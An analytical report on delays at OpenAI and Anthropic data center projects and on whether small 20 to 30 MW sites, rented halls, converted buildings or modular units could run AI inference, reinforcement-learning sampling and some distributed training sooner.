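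TeraWulf's 401 MW project for Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky, is further along in some respects. The site already has a working substation and high-voltage lines, and the engineering was about 90 percent complete in November. In August TeraWulf expected full delivery in early 2028. In November it gave the second quarter of 2028 but said its target had not changed.

The table combines Epoch AI's records with the dates that developers and OpenAI gave. Capacities are IT load unless marked as total.

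| Site and user | Date first given | Running in September 2026 | Latest date | Stated cause of any slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | Mid-2026 | 618 of 824 MW | About November 2026, estimated | None found |
| Milam County, Texas (OpenAI) | About March 2027, together with Lordstown | None as of July | Late 2028, estimated | None found |
| Lordstown, Ohio (OpenAI) | About March 2027, together with Milam | None as of April | No date | None found |
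| Shackelford County, Texas (OpenAI) | First building in late 2026 | None as of July | Late 2028 for the whole site, estimated | Not yet due |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (OpenAI) | Late 2028, estimated | None | Unchanged | Not yet due; Oracle warned about power |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin, and Saline Township, Michigan (OpenAI) | Late 2028, estimated | None as of April | Unchanged | Not yet due |
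| Lake Mariner CB-3, New York (Anthropic) | Mid-May 2026 | 42 MW | Delivered in early July | None found |
| Lake Mariner CB-4 (Anthropic) | Third quarter of 2026 | First hall due in late September | End of 2026 | None found |
| Lake Mariner CB-5 (Anthropic) | End of 2026 | None | End of March 2027 | "Customer aligned schedule" |
| Monarch, West Virginia (Anthropic) | 2027 | None | Unchanged | Not yet due |
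| Hawesville, Kentucky (Anthropic) | Late 2027 to early 2028 | None | Late 2027 to mid-2028 | Not yet due |

### Estimates for the whole industry

The most widely cited estimate comes from Sightline Climate, an energy research firm. According to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026), in February 2026 the firm counted 140 data centers due to open that year, totaling 16 GW, and expected 30 to 50 percent of them to be late. Some might never open. The main causes Sightline gave were limited power, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition.

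Only 5 GW of the 16 GW was already under construction. The other 11 GW showed no signs of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), even though a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. If none of that 11 GW were finished by the end of the year, 69 percent of the capacity would be late, well above Sightline's range. The range may be lower because it counts projects rather than gigawatts, or because Sightline allowed for construction that had begun without any public sign. The range is a forecast from early in the year, so it does not show how many sites missed their dates.

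Goldman Sachs instead looked at past performance and found that about 72 percent of data centers scheduled to open within the following four quarters opened on time. The other 28 percent or so were late, close to the 26 percent Sightline found for 2025. Goldman used schedules from the data company Aterio, which combines permits, official announcements and satellite images.

Projects due further in the future do worse. In September, Martucci (2026) reported in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that Goldman expected only 50 to 60 percent of planned capacity to come online in the next two years. Some of the missing capacity was probably never going to be built, since a developer that applies in three places may intend to build in only one. The figure is therefore a better guide to how far to discount announcements than to how slowly crews build.

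A regulatory data firm counted at least 47 large US projects that ran late, failed to win approval or were withdrawn by their developers during 2026, according to the Financial Times. The count covers only large projects and combines delays with cancellations. Calculating a rate would also require the number of projects that went ahead.

Satellite images help verify what companies report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications. But images show roofs and cooling equipment much better than they show working chips, and Epoch AI has sometimes dated buildings too early. In April 2026 it counted four Abilene buildings as operating, totaling 0.6 GW. Five days later Oracle reported that 200 MW was operational, which matches the IT load of two buildings, and Epoch AI changed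 the start date of the other two to late May. It also counted all of CB-4 at Lake Mariner as running on October 31, based partly on a forecast TeraWulf had made in February, but only half of that building's halls had power in early November.

### Local opposition

In a Gallup poll from March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area. A Pew survey that summer found that 54 percent thought data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 percent in January, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. People also worry about water and about the cost and reliability of electricity. In Wisconsin, two projects by Microsoft and OpenAI could require the main utility to double its capacity to about 11 GW by the end of the decade, if they grow as large as the companies hope.

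Some governments have responded with bans or pauses. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium, giving regulators up to a year to write rules to protect electricity customers, the environment and the grid. In August there was a new moratorium on approvals in Texas, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and OpenAI's Michigan site has also met local opposition.

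These measures mostly affect projects that have not been approved. TeraWulf said New York's order would not change its schedule at Lake Mariner, according to The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining*. In Texas, builders already had nearly $90 billion of data centers under construction when the moratorium came. None of the delays at Abilene or Lake Mariner has a known link to local opposition. Bans are more likely to reduce how many sites are available for 2028 and later, and to push developers toward places that already have permission and power.

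### How much capacity is operating

Around May 2026, the writer Ed Zitron argued in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At that very little of the announced capacity was running. He had spent a week looking for completed data centers that broke ground in 2023 or 2024, and had found surprisingly few.

Zitron also argues that data center projects are described as more complete than they are. In October 2025 Amazon called its New Carlisle project "fully operational" when, by his account, only seven of 30 planned buildings were running. Headlines announced the opening of Abilene when one of its eight buildings was in use. Industry reports also include capacity "added to the funnel", which may be years from opening.

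Zitron's main example is Microsoft, which supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic. By his reading, Microsoft claimed to have added about 4 GW in two years. He could trace at most about 342 MW at its two best-known AI sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, and found that many of its other sites were at an early stage. He asked Microsoft whether its figures meant active, revenue-generating capacity, and a representative promised an answer but did not send one.

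Zitron was right about Abilene. He reported that two buildings were operating and a third was finished but nearly empty, which fits Oracle's figure of 200 MW better than Epoch AI's estimate at the time did. His argument about Microsoft is weaker, because a site he cannot find may still exist. He acknowledges that Microsoft does not announce every data center and that it also rents capacity from neoclouds.

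SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,246 MW of IT load and New Carlisle has also passed 1 GW, according to Epoch AI, so Zitron's statement that nobody had yet built a 1 GW data center is no longer true. The sites in Epoch AI's database, which is far from complete, together have about 15 GW of IT load. Zitron considers Epoch AI's capacity figures unreliable, and cites its earlier estimate of 425 MW for Colossus 1, which he puts at around 300 MW. Some of that gap may come from whether cooling and other overhead are counted, since 340 MW of IT load plus 25 percent for overhead is 425 MW.

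Developers' best evidence is the rent they collect. TeraWulf's revenue from data center leases nearly doubled, from $32 million in the second quarter of 2026 to $63 million in the third, as more of Lake Mariner came into use. Oracle's statement about Abilene was about buildings it had already delivered to its customer. Projects that have broken ground are also more likely to be finished, according to Business Report, because by then the developer has usually secured equipment, workers and financing. This is compatible with much of Zitron's evidence, since a site can be far along in construction and still have nothing running.

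OpenAI in effect answers with its claim to have had about 1.9 GW in total at the end of 2025. Abilene had only 206 MW of IT load at the time, so very little of that total can have come from Stargate and most must have come from other suppliers. OpenAI has not published a list of sites that would let outsiders check. Anthropic has made no comparable claim about its total and has told investors that it is short of compute. Zitron treats Anthropic's move into Colossus 1, a site full of older chips, as evidence that newer capacity was not arriving fast enough.

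## Which AI work can run at a small site

OpenAI and Anthropic could run inference at 20 or 30 MW sites before their large campuses open, because it fits easily in that much power. Part of training fits too, although Santos, relaying CNBC's report, describes training as work for large, tightly linked clusters.

### How inference divides

Requests to an AI model are independent of each other, so data centers in different countries can handle them separately. An operator can run many replicas, or complete copies of a model, and send each request to one that has room. A second site just adds replicas, as the analyst Jabez Tan also told CNBC.

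The chips inside a replica depend on each other much more. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the operator spreads it over several. These chips exchange intermediate results many times for every token (a word or part of a word) the model produces, so they have to sit close together, usually in one server or rack.

Covenant-72B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, gives an idea of how much hardware a replica needs. It has 72 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). At two bytes each, the weights take up 144 GB.

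A replica also needs memory for the context of each request it is handling. For every token of the request and of the answer so far, the model stores "keys" and "values" in each layer, so that it does not have to process the whole text again to produce the next token. Covenant-72B has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each. Its width of 8,192, divided among 64 attention heads, gives 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for one token take up:

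2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. A request of that length needs about 2.7 GB.

An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB of memory. Two could hold the weights but would have only 16 GB left for contexts. Four have 320 GB. If the operator sets aside a tenth for working memory, 144 GB remains after loading the weights, enough for 53 full-length requests at once. The site's 25 MW of IT load could power about 18,000 chips like those at Colossus 1. They could run about 4,500 four-chip replicas and hold some 240,000 full-length requests in memory. How quickly each user gets an answer would depend on the chips' speed.

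OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the size of their models, which are probably much larger. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token. He assumed that the models use an eighth of their parameters at a time, which implies about 3.6 trillion in total. All of them have to stay in memory, where they would take up 3.6 TB at one byte each. A rack of 72 GB200 chips has about 13 TB, so one rack could hold a replica with plenty of room for contexts, and 25 MW of IT load could power just under 170 racks. If the models are three times as large as Nesov guessed, a replica would need about two racks, and the site could still run more than 80 replicas.

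### What dividing inference costs

Several small pools of chips need more spare capacity than one large pool to absorb random swings in demand, but the difference hardly matters for a popular model. Suppose a site handles an average of 100,000 independent requests at a time. The typical random swing is the square root of that number, about 316. To handle swings three times that size, the site needs about 1 percent spare capacity. A site 40 times as large needs 0.15 percent for the same level of protection.

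Splitting a model across many sites requires proportionally more spare capacity when the model has few users. If each of 40 sites handles only 100 requests at a time for an older or specialized model, each site needs 30 percent spare capacity for that model. If the sites' capacity were pooled, it would need less than 5 percent. A company with small sites would therefore do better to run its most popular models there and keep the others at a few larger sites.

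Most idle capacity probably exists because people in one region tend to work at the same hours, so demand rises and falls together at every site that serves them. Splitting capacity among small sites does not make this worse, and a site in its quiet hours can take requests from a busy site in another time zone. A company can also fill quiet hours with work that has no deadline. Small sites limit the effect of a breakdown, since a power failure at one of 40 equal sites takes out only 2.5 percent of capacity.

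Moving requests between sites is harder in the middle of a conversation. The site that handled the earlier messages may still have the stored context, and a different site would have to copy or recompute it. The text of an 8,192-token conversation is about 30 kilobytes, but Covenant-72B's stored context for it is about 80,000 times as large. Copying that context over a link of 2 gigabits per second (Gbps) would take about 11 seconds, while four H100s could recompute it in about one. For short conversations, a company can therefore send the text and recompute the context at the new site.

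Longer contexts take longer to recompute, and the same four chips would need at least 12 seconds for one with 16 times as many tokens. A coding agent may send hundreds of requests in a row, each including most of the previous context, so changing sites for every request would waste a lot of computing. The usual remedy is to keep each session at one site, but that makes it harder to move work off a busy site once it has started.

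Using many small sites also adds security risk, which is harder to measure. Each site that runs whole replicas has a full set of the model's weights, and anyone who copied them could run the model without the company's permission. Over a 5 Gbps connection, someone could copy 3.6 TB of weights out of a building in a little over an hour and a half. A large campus also holds many copies, but the same guards, staff and network monitoring protect all of them. Forty small sites would each need their own protections, perhaps from several different landlords. This may be a reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to prefer a few small sites with trusted operators over many scattered ones.

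### When distance to the user matters

Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers per second, so each 1,000 kilometers between user and data center adds about 10 milliseconds to the round trip. London and northern Virginia are about 6,000 kilometers apart, so the delay between them is at least 60 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer will not notice it. Even for an agent that sends 200 requests one after another, the distance would add only about 12 seconds.

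Distance matters more for spoken conversation, live translation and code suggestions that appear as a programmer types. These need a response within a few hundred milliseconds, and the model takes much of that time. Distance does not matter for processing a stack of documents overnight.

JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* makes the stronger claim that inference "requires geographical distribution to reduce latency", the delay before a response. That seems too broad. JLL also ranks how soon a site can get power above latency as a criterion for choosing sites. In the first phase of the forecast in its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026), 80 percent of the world's AI inference takes place in fewer than 50 clusters. For most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, a small site's available power probably matters more than its location, except for customers who need their data to stay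 in a particular country.

### Why training prefers one cluster

In standard training, many replicas of the model work in parallel on different pieces of text. At each step, every replica calculates a gradient, which describes how its parameters should change. The replicas then average their gradients and apply the same update before any can start the next step. One slow or broken chip can therefore hold up all the others, as Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

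Very fast links make these exchanges quick within a building, but between buildings they can take far longer than the computation. For a model the size of Covenant-72B, a gradient at two bytes per parameter is 144 GB, which takes almost four minutes to send at 5 Gbps. Covenant-72B trained for more than 110,000 steps, so exchanging full gradients at every step would have meant about 290 days of waiting. Over a much slower home connection, with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbps), the largest model that could synchronize in under ten minutes has only 600 million parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

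The main solution is to synchronize less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, *H*, and only then compares results with the others. In simplified form, the update is:

new shared weights = old shared weights − *α* × average over sites of (old shared weights − site's current weights)

If *α* is 1, this averages the sites' weights. DiLoCo also adds momentum from earlier rounds to the average difference, because that gives a better model. Either way, the sites exchange data once every *H* steps instead of at every step. Their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse if *H* is too large.

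### Results from training across sites

INTELLECT-1 is a model with 10 billion parameters from late 2024. Its developers trained it on up to 14 servers connected over the internet, with *H* set to 100. The servers computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes synchronizing, so they computed 82.1 percent of the time.

Later methods lost less time to communication. SparseLoCo, from 2025, sends only the largest changes to the model, stores each one in two bits, and saves what it leaves out for the next round. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the servers spent 95.7 percent of their time computing. Lidin and colleagues then used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B in rounds of 30 steps. In each round, up to 20 servers, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, computed for 20 minutes and synchronized for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 percent of their time computing.

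Lidin and colleagues state that each node had at most 500 Mbps for downloads and 110 Mbps for uploads. Those speeds look too low for a 70-second exchange. One server's update is about 2 GB with the compression they describe, so downloading 20 of them at 500 Mbps would take more than ten minutes. The limit may have applied to each of a server's eight chips, which would give the server 4 Gbps, still a modest connection for a data center.

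Covenant-72B performs about as well as older models of similar size that companies trained in single clusters. It scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, against 65.6 percent for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored lower, with 80.6 percent against 84.3. LLaMA-2-70B dates from 2023 and was trained on nearly twice as much text, so neither comparison isolates the effect of training over the internet. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter distributed model from 2025, scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would give, so keeping chips busy is evidently not enough to produce a good model.

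Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across its own data centers in four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. It says training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The system, Decoupled DiLoCo, divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step while computation continues. A central coordinator merges the results from whichever sites are ready, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text.

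Douillard and colleagues found that models with up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well when trained with Decoupled DiLoCo as when trained conventionally. At 5 billion parameters, the Decoupled DiLoCo model averaged 69.8 percent on text tests, compared with 70.1 percent for the conventionally trained model, and its training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

Two of their other experiments are relevant to a company that collects small sites one at a time. In one, half the groups of chips were of a different type, and the slowest group ran 18 percent behind the fastest before the researchers added further variation. Waiting for every group reduced useful computing time to 84 percent, while Decoupled DiLoCo kept it at 100 percent and produced a model that was about as good. In the other, extra chips joined a run for part of the time, as they might at night. With up to four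 times the usual number of chips, Decoupled DiLoCo cut training time by 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for the standard method. Both experiments used models with only 2 billion parameters.

| Run | Parameters | Hardware | Links | Time spent computing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers | Internet | 82.1% | Lidin and colleagues |
| SparseLoCo test, 2025 | 8 billion | 15 servers | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up (stated) | 95.7% | Lidin and colleagues |
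| Psyche Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | — | Internet | — | Lidin and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 servers | 500 Mbps down, 110 Mbps up (stated) | 94.5% | Lidin and colleagues |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2 to 5 Gbps | — | Google DeepMind |

In July 2026 a different approach removed the need for each participant to hold a whole replica. *Agora* (Pluralis Research, 2026) reports training an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 machines, most with consumer chips and internet connections. Each machine held only one stage of the model, so none ever had all the weights. That would help with the security problem, but the approach would probably be too slow for answering users, because every token's intermediate results would have to pass between distant sites.

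All these runs were tiny by the standards of OpenAI and Anthropic. Covenant-72B, the largest model in the table, took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, based on the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Its 160 or so chips would have drawn roughly a third of a megawatt, or about 1% of the power of one 25 MW site.

Model quality may be a bigger obstacle than link speed to training larger models across sites. With SparseLoCo's compression, an update for a trillion-parameter model would be about 27 GB, and two sites could exchange updates over a 5 Gbps link in under a minute. Doing so every 20 minutes would take up only a few percent of their time. It is less certain that a model that large would be as good as one trained in a single cluster. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compares better with standard training as models grow, but they had no results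 for models anywhere near that size.

### Generating samples for reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve science problems and write code, among other things, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

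In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and each attempt is independent of the others, so a small site can generate them with its own copies of the model and send back the text and scores. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes of text. Adjusting the weights still requires closely linked chips, but those can be at another site.

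Sending the new weights back to the small site is slower. A 3.6 TB model takes more than an hour and a half to send at 5 Gbps, and the small site meanwhile generates attempts with an older version. The trainer can correct for a small difference between versions, but attempts from a much older version are less useful. Faster links, or sending only the changes, would reduce the delay. Unlike in standard pretraining, the small site can keep working while it waits.

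OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to want capacity for reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. Kaplan presented this as an example of what reinforcement learning can add, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The scores are not perfectly comparable because Anthropic used different test settings.

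### Training a whole model in 25 MW

A small site might be able to train a competitive model on its own. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

If each of the 18,000 or so chips at a 25 MW site performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 10²⁶ operations take:

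10²⁶ ÷ (18,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 14 million seconds, or a little over five months

The assumed speed is about 40 percent of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision, a reasonable rate for a large training run. The calculation also assumes that all the chips work on the same model without interruption and that a fast network connects them. The table shows how the time changes with the site's size and chips.

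| Site | Chips, or H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 MW of IT load, Colossus 1 mix | 14,700 | 6.5 months |
| 25 MW of IT load, Colossus 1 mix | 18,000 | 5.3 months |
| 30 MW of IT load, Colossus 1 mix | 22,000 | 4.3 months |
| 25 MW in total, Colossus 1 mix | 13,100 | 7.3 months |
| 25 MW of IT load, newer chips as at Abilene | 31,000 | 3.1 months |

Small sites can therefore handle some training as well as inference. But a company with a choice would probably still train its main models on something larger. Five months is a long time when competitors release new models every few months, and a cluster ten times the size could finish in about 16 days. Researchers also need compute to try out many ideas before the final training run. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that compute remains an important basis for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*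 (2026).

Kaplan's figure also covers only most of the year's Claude models, and the exceptions may well include the largest. Nesov considers a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5, which would take the same 25 MW site about 16 months. He expects Anthropic's next larger model to need about 1.5 × 10²⁷, which would take the site more than six and a half years. OpenAI's models may also need more compute than Anthropic's. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data.

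Training a model on 18,000 chips requires a network that connects all of them, while inference needs fast links only among the chips running each copy of the model. If OpenAI or Anthropic rented a few rooms in an existing building, inference and generating samples would be easier to run there than training.

### How much of the work will be inference

JLL forecasts that inference will grow from 9 percent of data center workloads in 2025 to 37 percent in 2030, and that it could overtake training in 2027. The 2025 figures are probably estimates rather than measurements, since JLL credits them only to its own research and does not explain its method.

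JLL expects training's share of capacity to fall from 14 to 13 percent while total capacity grows from about 103 GW to 200 GW, so training would still grow from about 14 GW to 26 GW. Inference would grow from about 9 GW to 74 GW.

McKinsey's *The future AI workload* puts inference at roughly 30 to 40 percent of data center demand in 2030, close to JLL's figure. JLL acknowledges that its forecast depends on applications that did not yet exist at scale. It published the forecast in January 2026, before most of that year's surge in Anthropic's revenue, so demand for inference may have grown faster than JLL expected.

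Better chips and software could slow the growth in the megawatts needed. Capacity for agentic inference, which serves AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in a year while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Each unit of compute could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Even so, JLL's forecast implies about 65 GW of additional inference capacity by 2030, equal to 2,600 sites of 25 MW each. Large campuses can run inference just as well and will probably do most of it once they open. But Nvidia plans to study small inference sites, which suggests that they may have a lasting role too.

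## How a small site can be ready sooner

A 25 MW site can open sooner than a gigawatt campus mainly because it can use power that is already available, while a campus often has to wait for new substations, transmission lines or power plants. Smaller amounts of spare power are available in data centers with empty halls, at sites with room to grow and at utility substations. A company can rent an empty hall, expand or convert an existing site, or truck factory-built units to wherever there is power.

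In each case someone still has to install the chips, but that should not take long at a site this small. An IT load of 25 MW can power about 12,000 GB200 chips, which would take about three weeks to install at the pace Epoch AI estimates for the first building at Abilene.

### Renting space that already has power

A tenant leases a vacant hall, has it fitted out for its machines and moves them in. The landlord already has the land, permits, grid connection, building and backup power, so the tenant avoids most of the steps that delay a gigawatt project.

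Most of the remaining time goes into the fit-out. The real estate firm CBRE (2026) says this used to take weeks but now takes several months, because tenants want more power per rack and electrical and cooling equipment is scarce. Converting an air-cooled hall to liquid cooling can add more than six months. A tenant that signed a lease in September 2026 might have started running chips around the start of 2027 in a suitable hall, or in the spring of 2027 or later in one that needed conversion. Axios says a new building takes 12 to 18 months, so one begun the same month would have opened between September 2027 and March 2028.

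Renting chips that are already running, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, is faster still. Neoclouds are one possible source, since some took data center space early. In Europe they moved into vacant halls originally meant for hyperscalers, CBRE's Andrew Jay told Asset Physics. Neoclouds bought 414 MW of European capacity in the first nine months of 2025, up from 133 MW in the same period of 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *CBRE charts rise of neocloud providers within European colocation market*. But a customer can skip the wait only if the neocloud has unreserved chips.

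### Expanding or converting an existing site

An operator can also get more out of a site it already has. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports that at a September 2026 conference, Microsoft's Sonia Hingorany urged operators to consider upgrading buildings, replacing old equipment and reclaiming unused power before building anything new. The operator first works out how much power the site can spare, then clears out old machines, upgrades the electrical and cooling systems, and installs the new chips. It usually avoids buying land and may avoid rezoning and a new grid connection.

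Colossus 1 reached 35 MW in a former factory in about three and a half months, which is probably close to the best case. For a new building on a site with spare power, 12 to 18 months is more realistic, because the spare power shortens the wait for a grid connection but not the construction.

Existing permission can also help. Amsterdam has a moratorium on new data center projects larger than 70 MW, and some operators, including Pure DC, won approval by reusing plans the authorities had already accepted, according to w.media's *FLAP-D markets plagued by grid constraints and moratoriums* (2026). A new 25 MW project would fall below the limit but would still face the power shortage in the city center.

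The main difficulty with older buildings is the power that AI chips need in each rack. Air-cooled halls typically supply 3 to 10 kilowatts per rack, according to CBRE, while a GB200 rack with its share of networking needs about 150. Fewer than 170 GB200 racks would use all 25 MW in a hall designed for 2,500 racks of 10 kilowatts, so floor space is rarely the problem. The landlord has to supply each rack with about 15 times as much electricity and remove about 15 times as much heat, which requires heavier electrical equipment and a liquid cooling loop.

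CBRE finds that in many air-cooled data centers, a few dense racks now use much of the power while part of the floor sits empty. Some of that floor is still useful, because generators and batteries take up as much room as before.

A building converted for today's racks may need another upgrade within a few years to suit the next generation of chips. Mike Bahr, who runs data centers for the trading firm DRW, told the same conference that operators should prepare for much higher voltages, and other panelists discussed 800-volt direct-current systems.

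OpenAI or Anthropic could avoid much of the conversion by using older chips. H100s usually come in servers of eight, which draw about 10 kilowatts, judging by the power draw at Colossus 1, so one server per rack roughly fits an air-cooled hall. But H100s supply about a third less computing from the same power than newer chips like those at Abilene.

### Factory-built units and Crusoe's Spark

A manufacturer can build a data center in sections, with the power and cooling equipment already inside, before anyone has chosen a site. Crews then prepare the ground and the power supply, trucks deliver the units, and the operator connects and tests them. This replaces most of the construction work on site, and choosing a location with spare power also avoids the wait for new substations and lines. The operator still needs land, permits and a utility's agreement.

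On September 17, 2026, the day before CNBC's report, Crusoe announced the initial closing of a $3.9 billion funding round from investors including Nvidia. The round valued Crusoe at $30.9 billion, including the new money. Crusoe, which built the Abilene campus, is putting the money into modular data centers called Spark, according to *Crusoe raises $3.9bn and starts trucking data centres to spare power* (Dina, 2026).

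When Crusoe (2025) launched Spark in June 2025, it described the units as a way to put computing close to where data originates, for industries from health care to autonomous vehicles. By September 2026, Crusoe was promoting them for AI inference more broadly. Its chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told The Wall Street Journal that "you don't actually need an Abilene to do that."

Crusoe claims that Spark cuts on-site construction from years to weeks. That doesn't include manufacturing, permits or the power connection, and "years" seems to refer to a large campus rather than an ordinary building. TechSpot's *This startup believes smaller, modular data centers can solve AI's infrastructure bottleneck* (2026) gives neither the capacity of a unit nor how long one takes to manufacture, so it is hard to estimate how long Crusoe would take to deliver 25 MW.

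The factory is in Brighton, Colorado, near Denver. According to the City of Brighton, it occupies 352,000 square feet, and Crusoe is investing $200 million and creating more than 200 jobs there. Lochmiller said the plant could eventually produce up to 1 GW of Spark capacity a year. Crusoe expected the first modules in the third quarter, according to BriefGlance's *Crusoe Bets $200M on Modular AI Factory Expansion*, so production was at best just starting in September 2026. Some Spark units were already running in Reno, Nevada, on solar panels and used electric-car batteries.

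It is less clear who will use the units. Crusoe has a five-year cloud agreement worth about $13 billion with the trading firm Jane Street and also supplies Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Mubadala-Backed Crusoe Raises More Than $3B at $30B Valuation*. Its cloud customers in October 2025 included the coding company Cursor and the AI cloud company Together AI, according to Converge Digest's *Crusoe hits $10B valuation to build gigawatt scale AI data centers*. Neither outlet describes any of these companies as a Spark customer or links OpenAI or Anthropic to the units.

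Crusoe may be the main user of its Spark units at first, in which case OpenAI or Anthropic would rent chips inside them instead of buying the units. Crusoe announced the factory as a way to add capacity to its own cloud and inference services, according to CCD Magazine's *Crusoe to Expand Manufacturing Capabilities with a New AI Facility in Brighton*. Large campuses also still make up most of Crusoe's business. Lochmiller put its contracted capacity at more than 6 GW, which is equal to six years of the factory's output at full speed.

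### Nvidia's study of sites beside substations

On February 3, 2026, the nonprofit energy research institute EPRI announced that it would study a similar idea with Nvidia, the real estate company Prologis and the data center builder InfraPartners, according to the American Public Power Association. The study covers data centers of 5 to 20 MW for "distributed inference", which spreads a model's users over many small data centers.

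The partners look for utility substations with spare capacity that have fiber-optic connections and suitable land or buildings nearby. EPRI helps choose the locations and will measure how well they work, while Prologis handles land and permits. InfraPartners supplies data centers that it builds largely off site. Nvidia provides the computing platform and helps find customers, and the utilities assess how much power each substation can spare.

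Substations also have spare capacity in their transformers and wires. EPRI's Ben Sooter said the substations they examined had about 5 MW available on average and 20 MW at most, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Your Next AI Query May Travel Where the Power Is* (2026), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. At that average, a typical 25 MW deployment would need five substations. Nvidia's Marc Spieler said the US has 55,000 substations. At 5 MW each, they would have 275 GW of spare capacity, far more than data centers could use in practice. Many substations will lack land or fiber nearby, and power plants and transmission lines still have to supply the electricity when demand peaks.

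The partners plan to handle those peaks by moving work between sites. Suppose a substation can carry 40 MW, and its other customers use up to 35 MW on the hottest days but no more than 30 MW the rest of the year. A data center that must run all the time can have only 5 MW, but one that can send its work elsewhere on the hottest days can have 10 MW. Sooter said shifting work could double the power available.

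Nvidia and EPRI expect to move work to other sites only about 0.1 percent of the time, or roughly nine hours a year. If one of 25 equal sites had to shut down, the other 24 would each take on about 4 percent more work, which should be manageable for inference.

The project has so far produced plans but little evidence about how quickly small sites can be ready. In February the partners aimed to have at least five pilot sites in development by the end of 2026. By May they planned about 25 sites across five utilities and aimed to start construction by the end of the year. Even on that schedule, up to 11 months would pass between the announcement and the first construction. Some of that time probably went into organizing a new kind of project, and later sites could move faster. Nvidia and EPRI do not appear to have published any results since.

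The table compares the options. The times run from a signed agreement or the start of work, and assume that chips are available.

| Option | Main steps | Likely time | What it avoids | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a hall suited to AI chips | Lease, fit-out, chips | Several months | Land, zoning, grid connection, construction | CBRE |
| Rent an air-cooled hall | Lease, new cooling and wiring, chips | Six months or more | Land, zoning, grid connection, construction | CBRE |
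| Convert an industrial building | New power and cooling systems, chips | 3.5 months at Colossus 1, usually longer | Most structural work | Epoch AI |
| Add a building to a site with spare power | Construction, fit-out, chips | 12 to 18 months | Land, much of the grid work | Axios |
| Place factory-built units | Site preparation, delivery, connection | Weeks on site (Crusoe's claim), plus permits and power | Most construction on site, new transmission lines | Dina |

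### The work of many small contracts

Matching Anthropic's contract with Nscale would take about 18 small deployments. Each would need its own search, technical inspection, network connections and security. Each would also need a separately negotiated contract, unless one supplier bundled several sites.

Leases are also getting more demanding. CBRE reports that landlords have become choosier about tenants' credit because so many tenants now depend on AI. Some leases make the tenant responsible for taxes, maintenance and insurance. More leases now also require tenants to pay for 60 to 85 percent of their reserved power, even if they use less. A tenant reserving 25 MW would have to pay for at least 15 to 21 MW. Since data centers rarely run at full capacity, a tenant with a high minimum could end up paying for electricity it doesn't use.

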